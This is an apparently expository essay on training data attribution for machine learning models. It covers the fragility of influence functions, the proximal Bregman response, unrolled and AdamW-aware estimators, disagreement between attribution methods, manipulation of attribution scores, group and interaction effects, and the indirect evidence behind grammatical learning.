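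An auditor of one deployed model should usually report the probability of necessity, with a range and a control. Reporting 0.20 instead would make the document look unlikely to be responsible when it probably was. An auditor who recommends retraining should also report the 0.10, because one new model in ten would still recommend the drug.

The choice of target matters less as a behaviour becomes more common across runs. If every model trained with a document shows the behaviour ($p_1 = 1$), both of Tian and Pearl's bounds equal the average effect, $1 - p_0$. Expected attribution then also gives the right probability for each individual model.

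## When the estimate itself can be trusted

Even when we have settled what an attribution should measure, an estimator can get it wrong. We can check only a few cells of a large attribution matrix by retraining, so for the rest we need other evidence, such as whether the scores stay the same when they should.

An estimator is robust if its scores stay roughly the same under changes that should not matter. For a fixed model, dataset and behaviour, these changes include using a different numerical approximation, rewording the query, substituting a smaller model for the full-sized one, and tampering with parameters without changing the outputs. Random variation between training runs is different, because attributions for a single model should vary with the run.

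Robustness does not guarantee accuracy. An estimator that returned the same ranking for every query would be perfectly robust but useless. A lack of robustness does indicate error, though, because if two versions of an estimator disagree about the same target, at least one is wrong.

### Two examples that trade places

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has curvature 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The gradients are (1, 0) for training example P, (0, 0.1) for training example Q, and (1, 0.25) for the query. Dividing by a curvature near zero is risky, so most software adds a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to every curvature. Apart from the factor $1/n$, the estimated effect of removing P is then $1/(1+\lambda)$, and that of removing Q is $0.025/(0.01+\lambda)$.

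| Damping | Query gradient | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, 0.25) | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.25) | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.15), after rewording | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Q ranks first only in the top row. More damping or a slight change in the query moves it to second. Both changes act through the low-curvature direction, where dividing by a small number magnifies any component in that direction.

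*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) analyses how changing the query image affects influence scores. An influence score is the product of a factor that depends on the test image and another that depends only on the training data. A small change $\delta$ to the test image changes its gradient by $\nabla_\theta\nabla_x\ell\cdot\delta$, which alters the scores of all the training examples. In a simple network, the scores become more fragile as the number of input dimensions grows.

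Rewording a question replaces whole tokens, so this analysis of tiny changes does not apply exactly, but the gradient still changes, which can reorder the scores in the same way. One safeguard is to attribute the average loss over many paraphrases. Because gradients add, each training example's influence score is then the average of its scores for the individual wordings. Comparing the rankings for each wording would also show how much of a ranking depends on one phrasing.

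### Why the assumptions fail in deep networks

The influence function assumes that the loss is convex and that training has converged. Deep networks usually meet neither condition, so their influence scores can be wrong in several ways.

A model predicts $a x_1 + b x_2$ and has two training examples. The input (1, 0) has the target 2, and the input (1, 1) has the target 5. Training from $a = b = 0$ ends at $a = 2$, $b = 3$, which fits both perfectly. Without the example (1, 0), every pair with $a + b = 5$ is a minimum. Retraining from zero ends at the nearest one, (2.5, 2.5), so the prediction for (1, 0) rises from 2 to 2.5. Continuing from the trained model leaves it at (2, 3), because the remaining example already fits. The influence function also gives no change, since an example that fits perfectly has no gradient. It agrees with continued training but does not capture the effect of retraining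 from scratch. Networks with more parameters than training examples have many such minima.

Training that stops early causes a different error. Suppose a model fitted to 2, 4 and 9 stops at 4, on its way to the minimum at 5. If we remove the 2 and train to the end, the model reaches 6.5. Of this change of 2.5, 1 comes from finishing the training rather than from removing the 2.

Negative curvature can reverse a score. Dividing by a curvature of 0.01 multiplies a gradient by 100, while dividing by −0.01 multiplies it by −100, so a small error in the curvature can turn a very helpful example into a very harmful one. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, the usual repair is to replace the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

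$$G = \frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_{y,i}\,J_i$$

Here $J_i$ describes how the model's outputs on example $i$ change with the parameters, and $H_{y,i}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The matrix $G$ leaves out the curvature of the network itself. With the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvatures, and damping makes any zero curvatures positive.

### The fragility experiments

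Koh and Liang (2017) showed that influence functions could predict the effect of retraining an image network with 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether this held more widely by comparing influence scores with the results of removing an example and continuing to train from the finished model.

Their smallest network classified iris flowers, and they could compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which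 has 50 layers.

The pattern had exceptions. On CIFAR-10, one network's correlation was higher without weight decay (0.73) than with it (0.63). Results also varied between test images for the same network.

Most of these correlations cover only the training examples with the highest scores. When Basu and colleagues instead used 100 training images from around the 30th percentile of the scores, the small network's correlations fell sharply. Part of this drop is expected, because examples with similar scores are harder to rank. But a global explanation built from a whole attribution matrix would rely on many of these middling scores.

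On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The measured effects were also doubtful, because two more passes through the data, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large could easily obscure the effect of a single training image.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and thought the proposed reason for the fragility was still unclear.

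### A more local quantity than retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that damped influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished. To remove example $k$, one finds the parameters that minimise

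$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. For new output $y$ and old output $y^s$, it equals $\ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$, which for squared error is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. Minimising the whole expression therefore makes the model fit example $k$ worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Unfinished training no longer matters, because the trained model already minimises the expression when nothing is removed.

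Bae and colleagues split the distance between retraining and an influence estimate into five parts. The model that stopped at 4 shows four of them if we remove the 2 and set $\lambda = 1/3$:

| Quantity | Final value | Change from 4 | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch to the minimum | 6.50 | +2.50 | |
| Continue from the trained model | 6.50 | +2.50 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
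| Penalise distance from the trained model | 5.67 | +1.67 | 0.83 (proximity gap) |
| Use the model's own predictions as targets (PBRF) | 4.67 | +0.67 | 1.00 (non-convergence gap) |
| Replace the response with a straight line | 4.50 | +0.50 | 0.17 (linearisation error) |

The warm-start gap is zero here because there is only one minimum. The fifth part, solver error, comes from inverting the curvature approximately. It is also zero here, because the curvature is a single number.

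Bae and colleagues measured the parts in real networks by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the outputs of the resulting models. Every part was small for logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. For image networks, an autoencoder, and a small language model, the warm-start, proximity, and non-convergence gaps were larger than the other two parts. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the language model, which they trained for only 10 passes to avoid overfitting.

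Across five networks on MNIST, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the effects of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. The correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Rank correlations based on so few deletions are imprecise, but the difference is large and consistent.

Changing the settings shifts error from one part to another. More damping reduces linearisation and solver error but widens the proximity gap. Longer training narrows the non-convergence gap. Removing more examples at once increases linearisation error and the warm-start gap.

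The non-convergence gap may also explain some of the fragility results, since the ImageNet network that Basu and colleagues used was evidently still changing. The warm-start gap cannot explain them, because Basu and colleagues also continued training from the trained model.

The PBRF gives developers of estimators a definite quantity to check against, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models. Bae and colleagues rightly add that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require the exact effect of retraining. But close agreement with the PBRF is less impressive than it sounds, because its definition already includes the damping that influence functions use and their restriction to models near the trained one. Agreement shows that the approximation works, but a user may need a different quantity. A global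 explanation based on the PBRF would describe what the finished model is sensitive to, but a developer could not use it to predict what a model trained from scratch on other data would do.

### Following the training run

Unrolling avoids these assumptions by tracing the run step by step. With plain gradient descent, and apart from a factor for the batch size, leaving example $i$ out of step $t$ changes the final behaviour by approximately

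$$\eta_t\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_sH_s)\Big]\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and $H_s$ is the curvature at step $s$. Omitting the example displaces the parameters slightly, and each factor $I-\eta_sH_s$ shrinks or stretches that displacement.

SOURCE avoids computing every factor by holding the curvature constant within each segment of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also holds the distribution of gradients constant within each segment, and used six checkpoints in its experiments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE treats gradients and curvatures as independent of each other within a segment.

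A short calculation shows why this helps. In a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, an example that pulls equally hard at every step moves the parameters, along a direction of curvature $\sigma$, in proportion to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\;\approx\;\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

The influence function uses $1/\sigma$ instead. If $\eta K = 10$, both formulas give 1 at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 0.01, the influence function gives 100 but the segment formula gives only 9.5, because the run was too short for the parameters to move that far. At zero curvature, the influence function is undefined, but the segment formula gives 10. The length of training therefore limits the scores without arbitrary damping.

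Each later segment multiplies the displacement by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. With the same numbers, almost none of the displacement would remain along the direction of curvature 1, but 90% would remain along the direction of curvature 0.01. This lets SOURCE handle models trained in stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, where an ordinary influence function assumes the final model is optimal for both datasets.

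Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, images, text classification and language modelling, using 100 random subsets of the training data and 5 to 100 runs per subset. They report that it predicted the effects of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Because they averaged over runs, they tested expected attribution, and the results give little evidence about any single run.

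Tracing the run also introduces new errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted effect of leaving an example out of one training step with the actual effect, which they measured by repeating the run exactly except for that omission. They sort the errors into three kinds: a formula that does not match the training set-up, approximations within the algorithm, and hardware effects such as rounding. They found the hardware effects to be small.

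The worst mismatch was the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses the second average to scale each step. Removing an example changes both averages and therefore many later steps. Deng and colleagues' remedy, AdamW-influence, tracks these changes along with the parameters. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects:

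| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every setting they tested, but the top row's increase of 500% still leaves a correlation close to zero.

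Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the model responds linearly to the removal of an example. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Deng and colleagues derive a formula that estimates it for each example without retraining, and its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

When choosing training data, it can therefore work better to estimate each example's effect over a shorter horizon, meaning fewer training steps ahead. Deng and colleagues scored candidates by their effect a fixed number of steps ahead, and the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. A global explanation cannot shorten the horizon this way, because it has to include data from early in training, whose scores are the least reliable.

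### When no straight line fits

Some failures are not the estimator's fault. An additive predictor gives each example one score, so as the example's weight falls from 1 to 0, the predicted behaviour follows a straight line. Suppose the true behaviour is 0 at weight 1, 4 at weight ½ and 0 again at weight 0. The best line is the constant 2, which is wrong by 2 at all three points. In general, the largest error of any straight line is at least

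$$\tfrac14\,\big|f(1)-2f(\tfrac12)+f(0)\big|$$

If small changes in weight make the behaviour change erratically, no additive predictor can capture it. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests this can happen in practice, since almost any disturbance early in training led to a different model.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) proposes a test of smoothness that trains the model on the original data, then with a small change to the data, and then with twice that change. If the parameters move similarly over both halves of the change, the response is nearly linear at that scale. For the mean of 2, 4 and 9, lowering the weight of the 9 from 1 to 0.9 changes the result by −0.138, and lowering it to 0.8 changes it by a further −0.148. These changes are similar, so the response is smooth.

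A developer can choose a smoother training procedure, and the same paper recommends searching for one that is both smooth and accurate. MAGIC depends on such procedures. An auditor of an existing model cannot do this, because a smoother procedure would produce a different model. Averaging over runs may also smooth the response, but it changes the target to the expected attribution across runs.

### Twelve methods on the same models

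Accurate estimators of the same target would agree with each other. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four paradigms: four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used text similarity according to a separate embedding model, and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

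Rank correlations between paradigms were low. Within a paradigm they were moderate overall, although only the two embedding methods agreed consistently. Schoenegger and Roth say in summary that agreement across paradigms depends heavily on the task, but their detailed results describe it as largely the same from task to task, and the choice of task explained very little of the variation. The low level of agreement is therefore better established than its dependence on the task.

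They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same paradigm. Across paradigms, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65%. Some gradient methods predicted one another well even though their rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

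That conclusion is doubtful. Their test fits a separate classifier for each query, with one score difference as its input and no intercept, so each classifier can only follow a method's order or reverse it. If the two methods order a share $c$ of pairs the same way, the accuracy is about the larger of $c$ and $1-c$. Kendall's $\tau$, a standard rank correlation, is $2c-1$. Apart from ties and sampling error, an accuracy of 75% therefore requires a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5.

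The average correlation can still be near zero if the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. Suppose one method ranks four documents A, B, C, D for each of two queries, while another ranks them A, B, C, D for the first query and D, C, B, A for the second. The average correlation is zero, but the classifier is right every time because it learns the direction for each query. Someone who wanted to replace a compute-heavy method with a lighter one would have to run both to know the direction.

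Low agreement between methods does not always mean error. Schoenegger and Roth inspected neighbouring documents for 60 pairings and found that word-overlap methods often responded to shared prompt templates, while gradient and embedding methods grouped examples with similar structure or behaviour. Word overlap is closer to measuring whether a document corroborates an output than whether it contributed to it, so there is no reason to expect it to match the effect of removing the document.

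When methods are meant to measure the same effect, disagreement between them is evidence against their accuracy. Suppose two estimators each have a correlation of $r$ with the true effects and a correlation of $c$ with each other. For ordinary (Pearson) correlations, $r$ can be at most $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. If the estimators are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with the true effects. Only retraining can show which estimator is more accurate, and Schoenegger and Roth deliberately did not test accuracy.

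They suggest combining methods from different paradigms for a fuller account. That could help if the account keeps the scores separate, but an average of word overlap and estimated influence would not estimate any definite quantity.

### Small models as stand-ins

Computing attribution scores on a small model and applying them to a large one would save a lot of computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared a language model with 57 million parameters to one with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. Both were trained on a range of datasets, and those that gave the small model a low test loss usually did the same for the large one. The strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

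This evidence concerns whole datasets, not individual documents. It fits Lee and colleagues' finding that claims about kinds of text held up better across runs than rankings of single texts did. A small model may therefore be good enough to show which broad kinds of data matter, but its list of the most influential documents needs to be checked separately.

Attribution scores may also differ with model size for legitimate reasons. A large model can learn from material that a small one cannot use, and a small model that never solves a type of problem has no successes to attribute to its training data. A difference between the two models' scores is an estimation error only if the small model's scores are meant to describe the large one.

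### Deliberate manipulation

People have a reason to manipulate attribution scores once money or blame depends on them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes realistic motives for doing so and carries out successful attacks on influence functions. The experiments used logistic regression on tabular data and on features from an image network, and the paper leaves attacks on large models to future work.

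Raw gradient similarity can be manipulated without changing a single prediction. Take a model that outputs $ab\,x_1 + c\,x_2$, with parameters $a$, $b$ and $c$. The similarity between the gradients of its output for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$(a^2+b^2)\,x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$$

With $a = b = 1$, the first term has a weight of 2. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the product $ab$ is still 1, so every prediction stays the same, but the weight rises to 100.01. A company that paid data suppliers by such a score could shift money towards those whose data resembled the queries in $x_1$, and no test of the model's outputs would detect the change.

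Choosing a convenient method may be easier still. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. In the example of P and Q, picking the damping would be enough. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the method and all its settings before seeing any scores, and by checking a few of the highly ranked examples with controlled reruns.

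## Why effects of single examples do not add up

Even exact scores for single examples may not tell us what a group of them did together. A global explanation has to describe the influence of kinds of data, such as news stories or worked arithmetic problems, and the easiest way to estimate it is to add up the members' scores in the attribution matrix. The sum is right only if effects are additive, meaning that for any group $S$

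$$f(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{1}_S)-f(\mathbf{1}) = \sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_S$ has a 1 for every example in $S$ and zeros elsewhere. The left side is the group effect and the right side is the sum of the leave-one-out effects.

*STRIDE* (2026) points out that attribution methods based on gradients or on a model's internal representations implicitly assume that the effects of single examples add up. Influence functions have this property because they multiply every example's gradient by the same $H^{-1}$. The additivity comes from the linear approximation, and the actual effects of retraining may not be additive.

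### Redundancy and dependence

Suppose the behaviour is 1 if a model has learned some fact and 0 if it hasn't, and only two documents, A and B, affect it. The documents are redundant if either is enough, as with two copies of the same biography. They are dependent if the model needs both. For example, to learn where a novel's author was born, the model may need one document that names the author and another that gives the author's birthplace.

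| Documents in the training data | Behaviour if redundant | Behaviour if dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The effect of removing documents is 1 if the model loses the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. When two documents are redundant, either one is enough to produce the behaviour, so each leave-one-out effect is 0, but removing both has an effect of 1. When two documents are dependent, the model needs both, so each leave-one-out effect is 1. These effects sum to 2, but removing both documents still has an effect of 1 because the model can lose the behaviour only once.

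Leave-one-out effects go wrong here because they measure each document only when the other is present. Data Shapley uses the Shapley value, which averages over cases with and without the other document. If the documents are added one at a time in random order, a document's Shapley value is the average rise in the behaviour when it is added. If the documents are redundant, the first one added raises the behaviour by 1 and the second adds nothing. If they are dependent, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each document comes first half the time, so its value is 1/2 in both cases.

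A linear datamodel gives the same answer. Random halves of a large training set contain each document about half the time, almost independently, so the four rows of the table are equally common. The coefficient for A is the average behaviour with A minus the average without it. That is $1 - \tfrac12$ for redundant documents and $\tfrac12 - 0$ for dependent ones. (The fitted intercepts do differ, at $+\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, but in a real dataset the intercept also absorbs the effects of everything else.)

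A score of 1/2 may be a fair way to divide a payment between the two documents' owners, but a developer can't tell from it whether deleting A would remove the fact.

In larger groups the scores also come apart from one another. Suppose that ten documents bear on the fact, and that either any one of them is enough or the model needs all ten. The group effect is 1 in both cases:

| Score of each document | Any one is enough | All ten needed |
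|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear datamodel, random halves | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Each datamodel coefficient is small because a document changes the outcome only in subsets where the other nine are all absent, or all present, which happens once in 512 draws. The ten coefficients sum to 0.02. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages, such as the moon's diameter, would be practically undetectable with a datamodel fitted this way.

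To tell redundancy from dependence, we need a score for the pair, such as $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{A only}) - v(\text{B only}) + v(\text{neither})$, where $v$ is the behaviour. This score is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the dependent pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form: any behaviour that depends on which of $d$ pieces of data are present can be written in exactly one way as a sum of terms for single pieces, pairs, triples and so on. There are $2^d$ of these terms, so even 24 pieces give nearly 17 million.

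### Summed influence and real group effects

These cases show that sums can fail, but not how often. Koh, Ang and colleagues ran the first broad test in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, which covered hospital readmission, spam, photographs, handwritten digits and links between chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They wanted to make the approximation fail, so in most groups the examples had something in common, such as similar features or a large influence on the same test item.

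Summed influence predicted the effect of retraining much better than Koh and colleagues expected. The sums were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Some of this agreement may reflect group size, since the largest groups were 100 times as big as the smallest. The models also had convex losses, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for neural networks.

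Their theory explains why the sums are too small. Suppose a group consists of $m$ copies of one training example, and let $h$ be roughly the share of the loss's curvature, in the direction of that example, that one copy supplies. For a model's prediction on a test item, a more accurate estimate of the group effect is

$$\frac{\text{summed influence}}{1-mh}$$

When one copy is removed, the remaining copies keep the model's parameters close to where they were, so each copy's influence is small. Removing all the copies also removes this constraint, so the summed influence underestimates the group's effect. The sum is too small by a factor of 1.1 if the group supplies 10% of the curvature, and by a factor of 10 if it supplies 90%. A group with a summed influence of 2 and a 10% share would then have an effect of about 2.2, while one with a summed influence of 1 and a 90% share would have an effect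 of 10, so summed influence would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the correlation between summed influence and actual effect broke down in this way, so the good results on real data are an empirical finding and are not guaranteed to hold on other data.

They also applied summed influence to groups that already existed in the data. In the chemical and disease dataset, hand-written rules labelled the examples. A rule's influence grew with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the number of examples a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence. Workers whose examples improved results on some genres of text worsened them on others. A global explanation needs statements like these, about sources of data and kinds of behaviour.

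*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) for the finding that existing estimators break down on groups whose members are very similar. Most influential subset selection is the task of finding the group of a given size whose removal would change a behaviour most. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that additive scores reduce this search to taking the highest-scoring examples, which over-counts near-duplicates. This method would also miss a redundant pair, since both documents have a leave-one-out effect of zero. For the same reason, a greedy search that removes one document at a time would not favour either document as its first removal.

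Redundancy makes the sum of single-example effects too large when one adds data and too small when one removes it. Adding two near-copies helps little more than adding one, but removing both hurts more than the effects of removing each one separately, added together.

### Correcting the sum

Either of the influence function's two linear approximations can spoil a group estimate, and different methods correct them.

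The Newton step corrects the estimated shift in the parameters by using the curvature without the removed data. Koh and colleagues found it very accurate on most of their datasets, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group, whereas ordinary influence functions use one inverse for all of them. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) shows that the remaining error depends on which examples are removed. Under the paper's assumptions, for a model with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ examples, removing $k$ at random gives a parameter error of order $kd/n^2$, while removing the worst group of that size gives $(kd+k^2)/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters and 1,000 removed examples, the second expression is 11 times the first. A method that passes a test on random groups may therefore do much worse on a group of closely related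 documents, which is the sort of group that would appear in an explanation.

Heo and colleagues instead correct the linear approximation to the behaviour. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ be the parameter shift due to example $i$, before dividing by $n$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over the group. Their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

$$\frac1n\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top u_S \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_\phi\, u_S$$

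where $H_\phi$ is the curvature of the behaviour. The first term is the usual sum. The second expands into one term $u_i^\top H_\phi u_j$ for every pair in the group, which is typically positive if the two examples push the model in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite directions.

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 shows what each correction does. Let the behaviour be the loss on a test number 6, and remove both the 4 and the 9, which leaves a mean of 2:

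| Method | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| Summed influence | 1.0 |
| Heo and colleagues' estimate | 1.5 |
| Sum of the two leave-one-out effects | 3.6 |
| Newton step | 7.5 |
| Retraining | 7.5 |

Removing two thirds of the data is an extreme test, and the quadratic loss again makes the Newton step exact. Heo and colleagues' correction is small here because it starts from the influence function's shift in the mean, which is −1, while the true shift is −3. They chose not to refine that shift because the parameters of a neural network may not respond smoothly to the data. According to them, this makes an earlier method that does refine the shift, by Basu, You and Feizi (2020), unstable.

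Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They chose groups of similar examples, removed each group and retrained from scratch. The rank correlation between ordinary influence and the true effects ranged from strong on one MNIST model to almost zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. They always measured the average loss on held-out data, so the tests do not show how well the method predicts narrower behaviours.

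For classifiers, Heo and colleagues also prove that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between the classes. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which fits a non-linear datamodel to CIFAR-10, similarly found redundancy among very similar images and synergy between images from different classes.

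Redundancy matters a good deal when choosing training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for choosing at random. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. The method computes two vectors per example in advance, so each choice requires only one inner product per remaining candidate.

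Adding up influence scores can also hide opposing effects within a group. Four examples with scores of 5, 5, −5 and −5 have the same total as four examples with scores of 0. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this spread as half the variance of the scores, which is 12.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. In their experiments, groups with more spread tended to have larger estimation errors. They therefore split each group into clusters and reweight the clusters using the curvature of the removed examples' losses. This predicted group effects better than the plain sum, but they checked it against the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining. The spread is still worth reporting in a global explanation, because a group with a total near zero and a large spread probably contains two kinds of data that should be described separately.

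### Scoring groups directly

Another approach is to choose groups of examples first and score only the groups. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) does this with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, and reports that it is up to 10 to 50 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. With influence functions, at least, this still treats effects as additive, because a group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) instead trains a network to pool several texts into one representation and predict their joint influence.

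*GUDA* (2026) estimates how an image generator would differ if a whole group of training images, such as all pictures in one artistic style, had been left out. Measuring this by retraining would take one run per group. *GUDA* instead uses unlearning, which alters the finished model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without the group. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the unlearning does this.

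None of these methods shows how the effects of groups combine. Heidari and colleagues model this by fitting a non-linear datamodel to groups of data. Let $z_A$ be 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $z_B$ the same way for B. The dependent pair is then $z_A z_B$, and the redundant pair is $1-(1-z_A)(1-z_B)$. Both expressions are built from products and stay short with ten documents or a hundred, although multiplying out the second would produce an enormous number of terms. Heidari and colleagues therefore approximate the behaviour by a sum of $R$ such products. This takes $2dR$ numbers for $d$ groups, or 240 for 24 groups and five products.

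They tested this on a task that requires chaining three additions, with training data split into 24 groups. Some groups taught the same step and others taught different steps. They trained small transformers from scratch, each on some of the groups. After 1,024 runs, one version of the method had 89% less prediction error than a linear datamodel. On a less artificial task, fine-tuning a model on facts, the share of variation explained rose only from 58% to 67%. The first task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the second result is probably a better guide to ordinary data. The method also needs hundreds of training runs and data already divided into a few dozen groups. It can describe how those groups interact, but it can't determine whether the data was divided into the right groups.

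### Learning from indirect evidence

Some behaviours have no obvious source documents. For example, Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the direct examples of various grammatical constructions from a training set and found that language models still learned them. The models must have used indirect evidence, meaning sentences that do not contain the construction but are informative about it.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find those sentences. They trained five 67-million-parameter language models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the starting parameters. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as whether a sentence about several adults ends in "themselves" or "herself". As the behaviour to explain, they used a smooth measure of how strongly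 the model preferred the correct sentences, averaged over a few hundred pairs. For each phenomenon, they scored every training sentence, with a correction like RelatIF's for large gradients, and used hand-written rules to discard sentences that contained the construction. They treated the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.

To check these groups, Dai and colleagues removed each one and trained again from the same starting parameters with the same data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Accuracy on pairs that had played no part in the scoring fell further without the indirect evidence for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Four of the phenomena show the range:

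| Phenomenon | Original accuracy (%) | Without random sentences (%) | Without indirect evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects and verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 |
| "This" and "these" with nouns | 94.1 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 |

The effects were also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3. Shared words do not explain the larger drop, because removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less.

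For "this" and "these", the loss of accuracy comes to roughly one additional error for every 260 sentences removed. Removing the whole group had a clear effect. The experiment did not test single sentences, but at that rate the effect of removing one would be far too small to detect among the differences between training runs.

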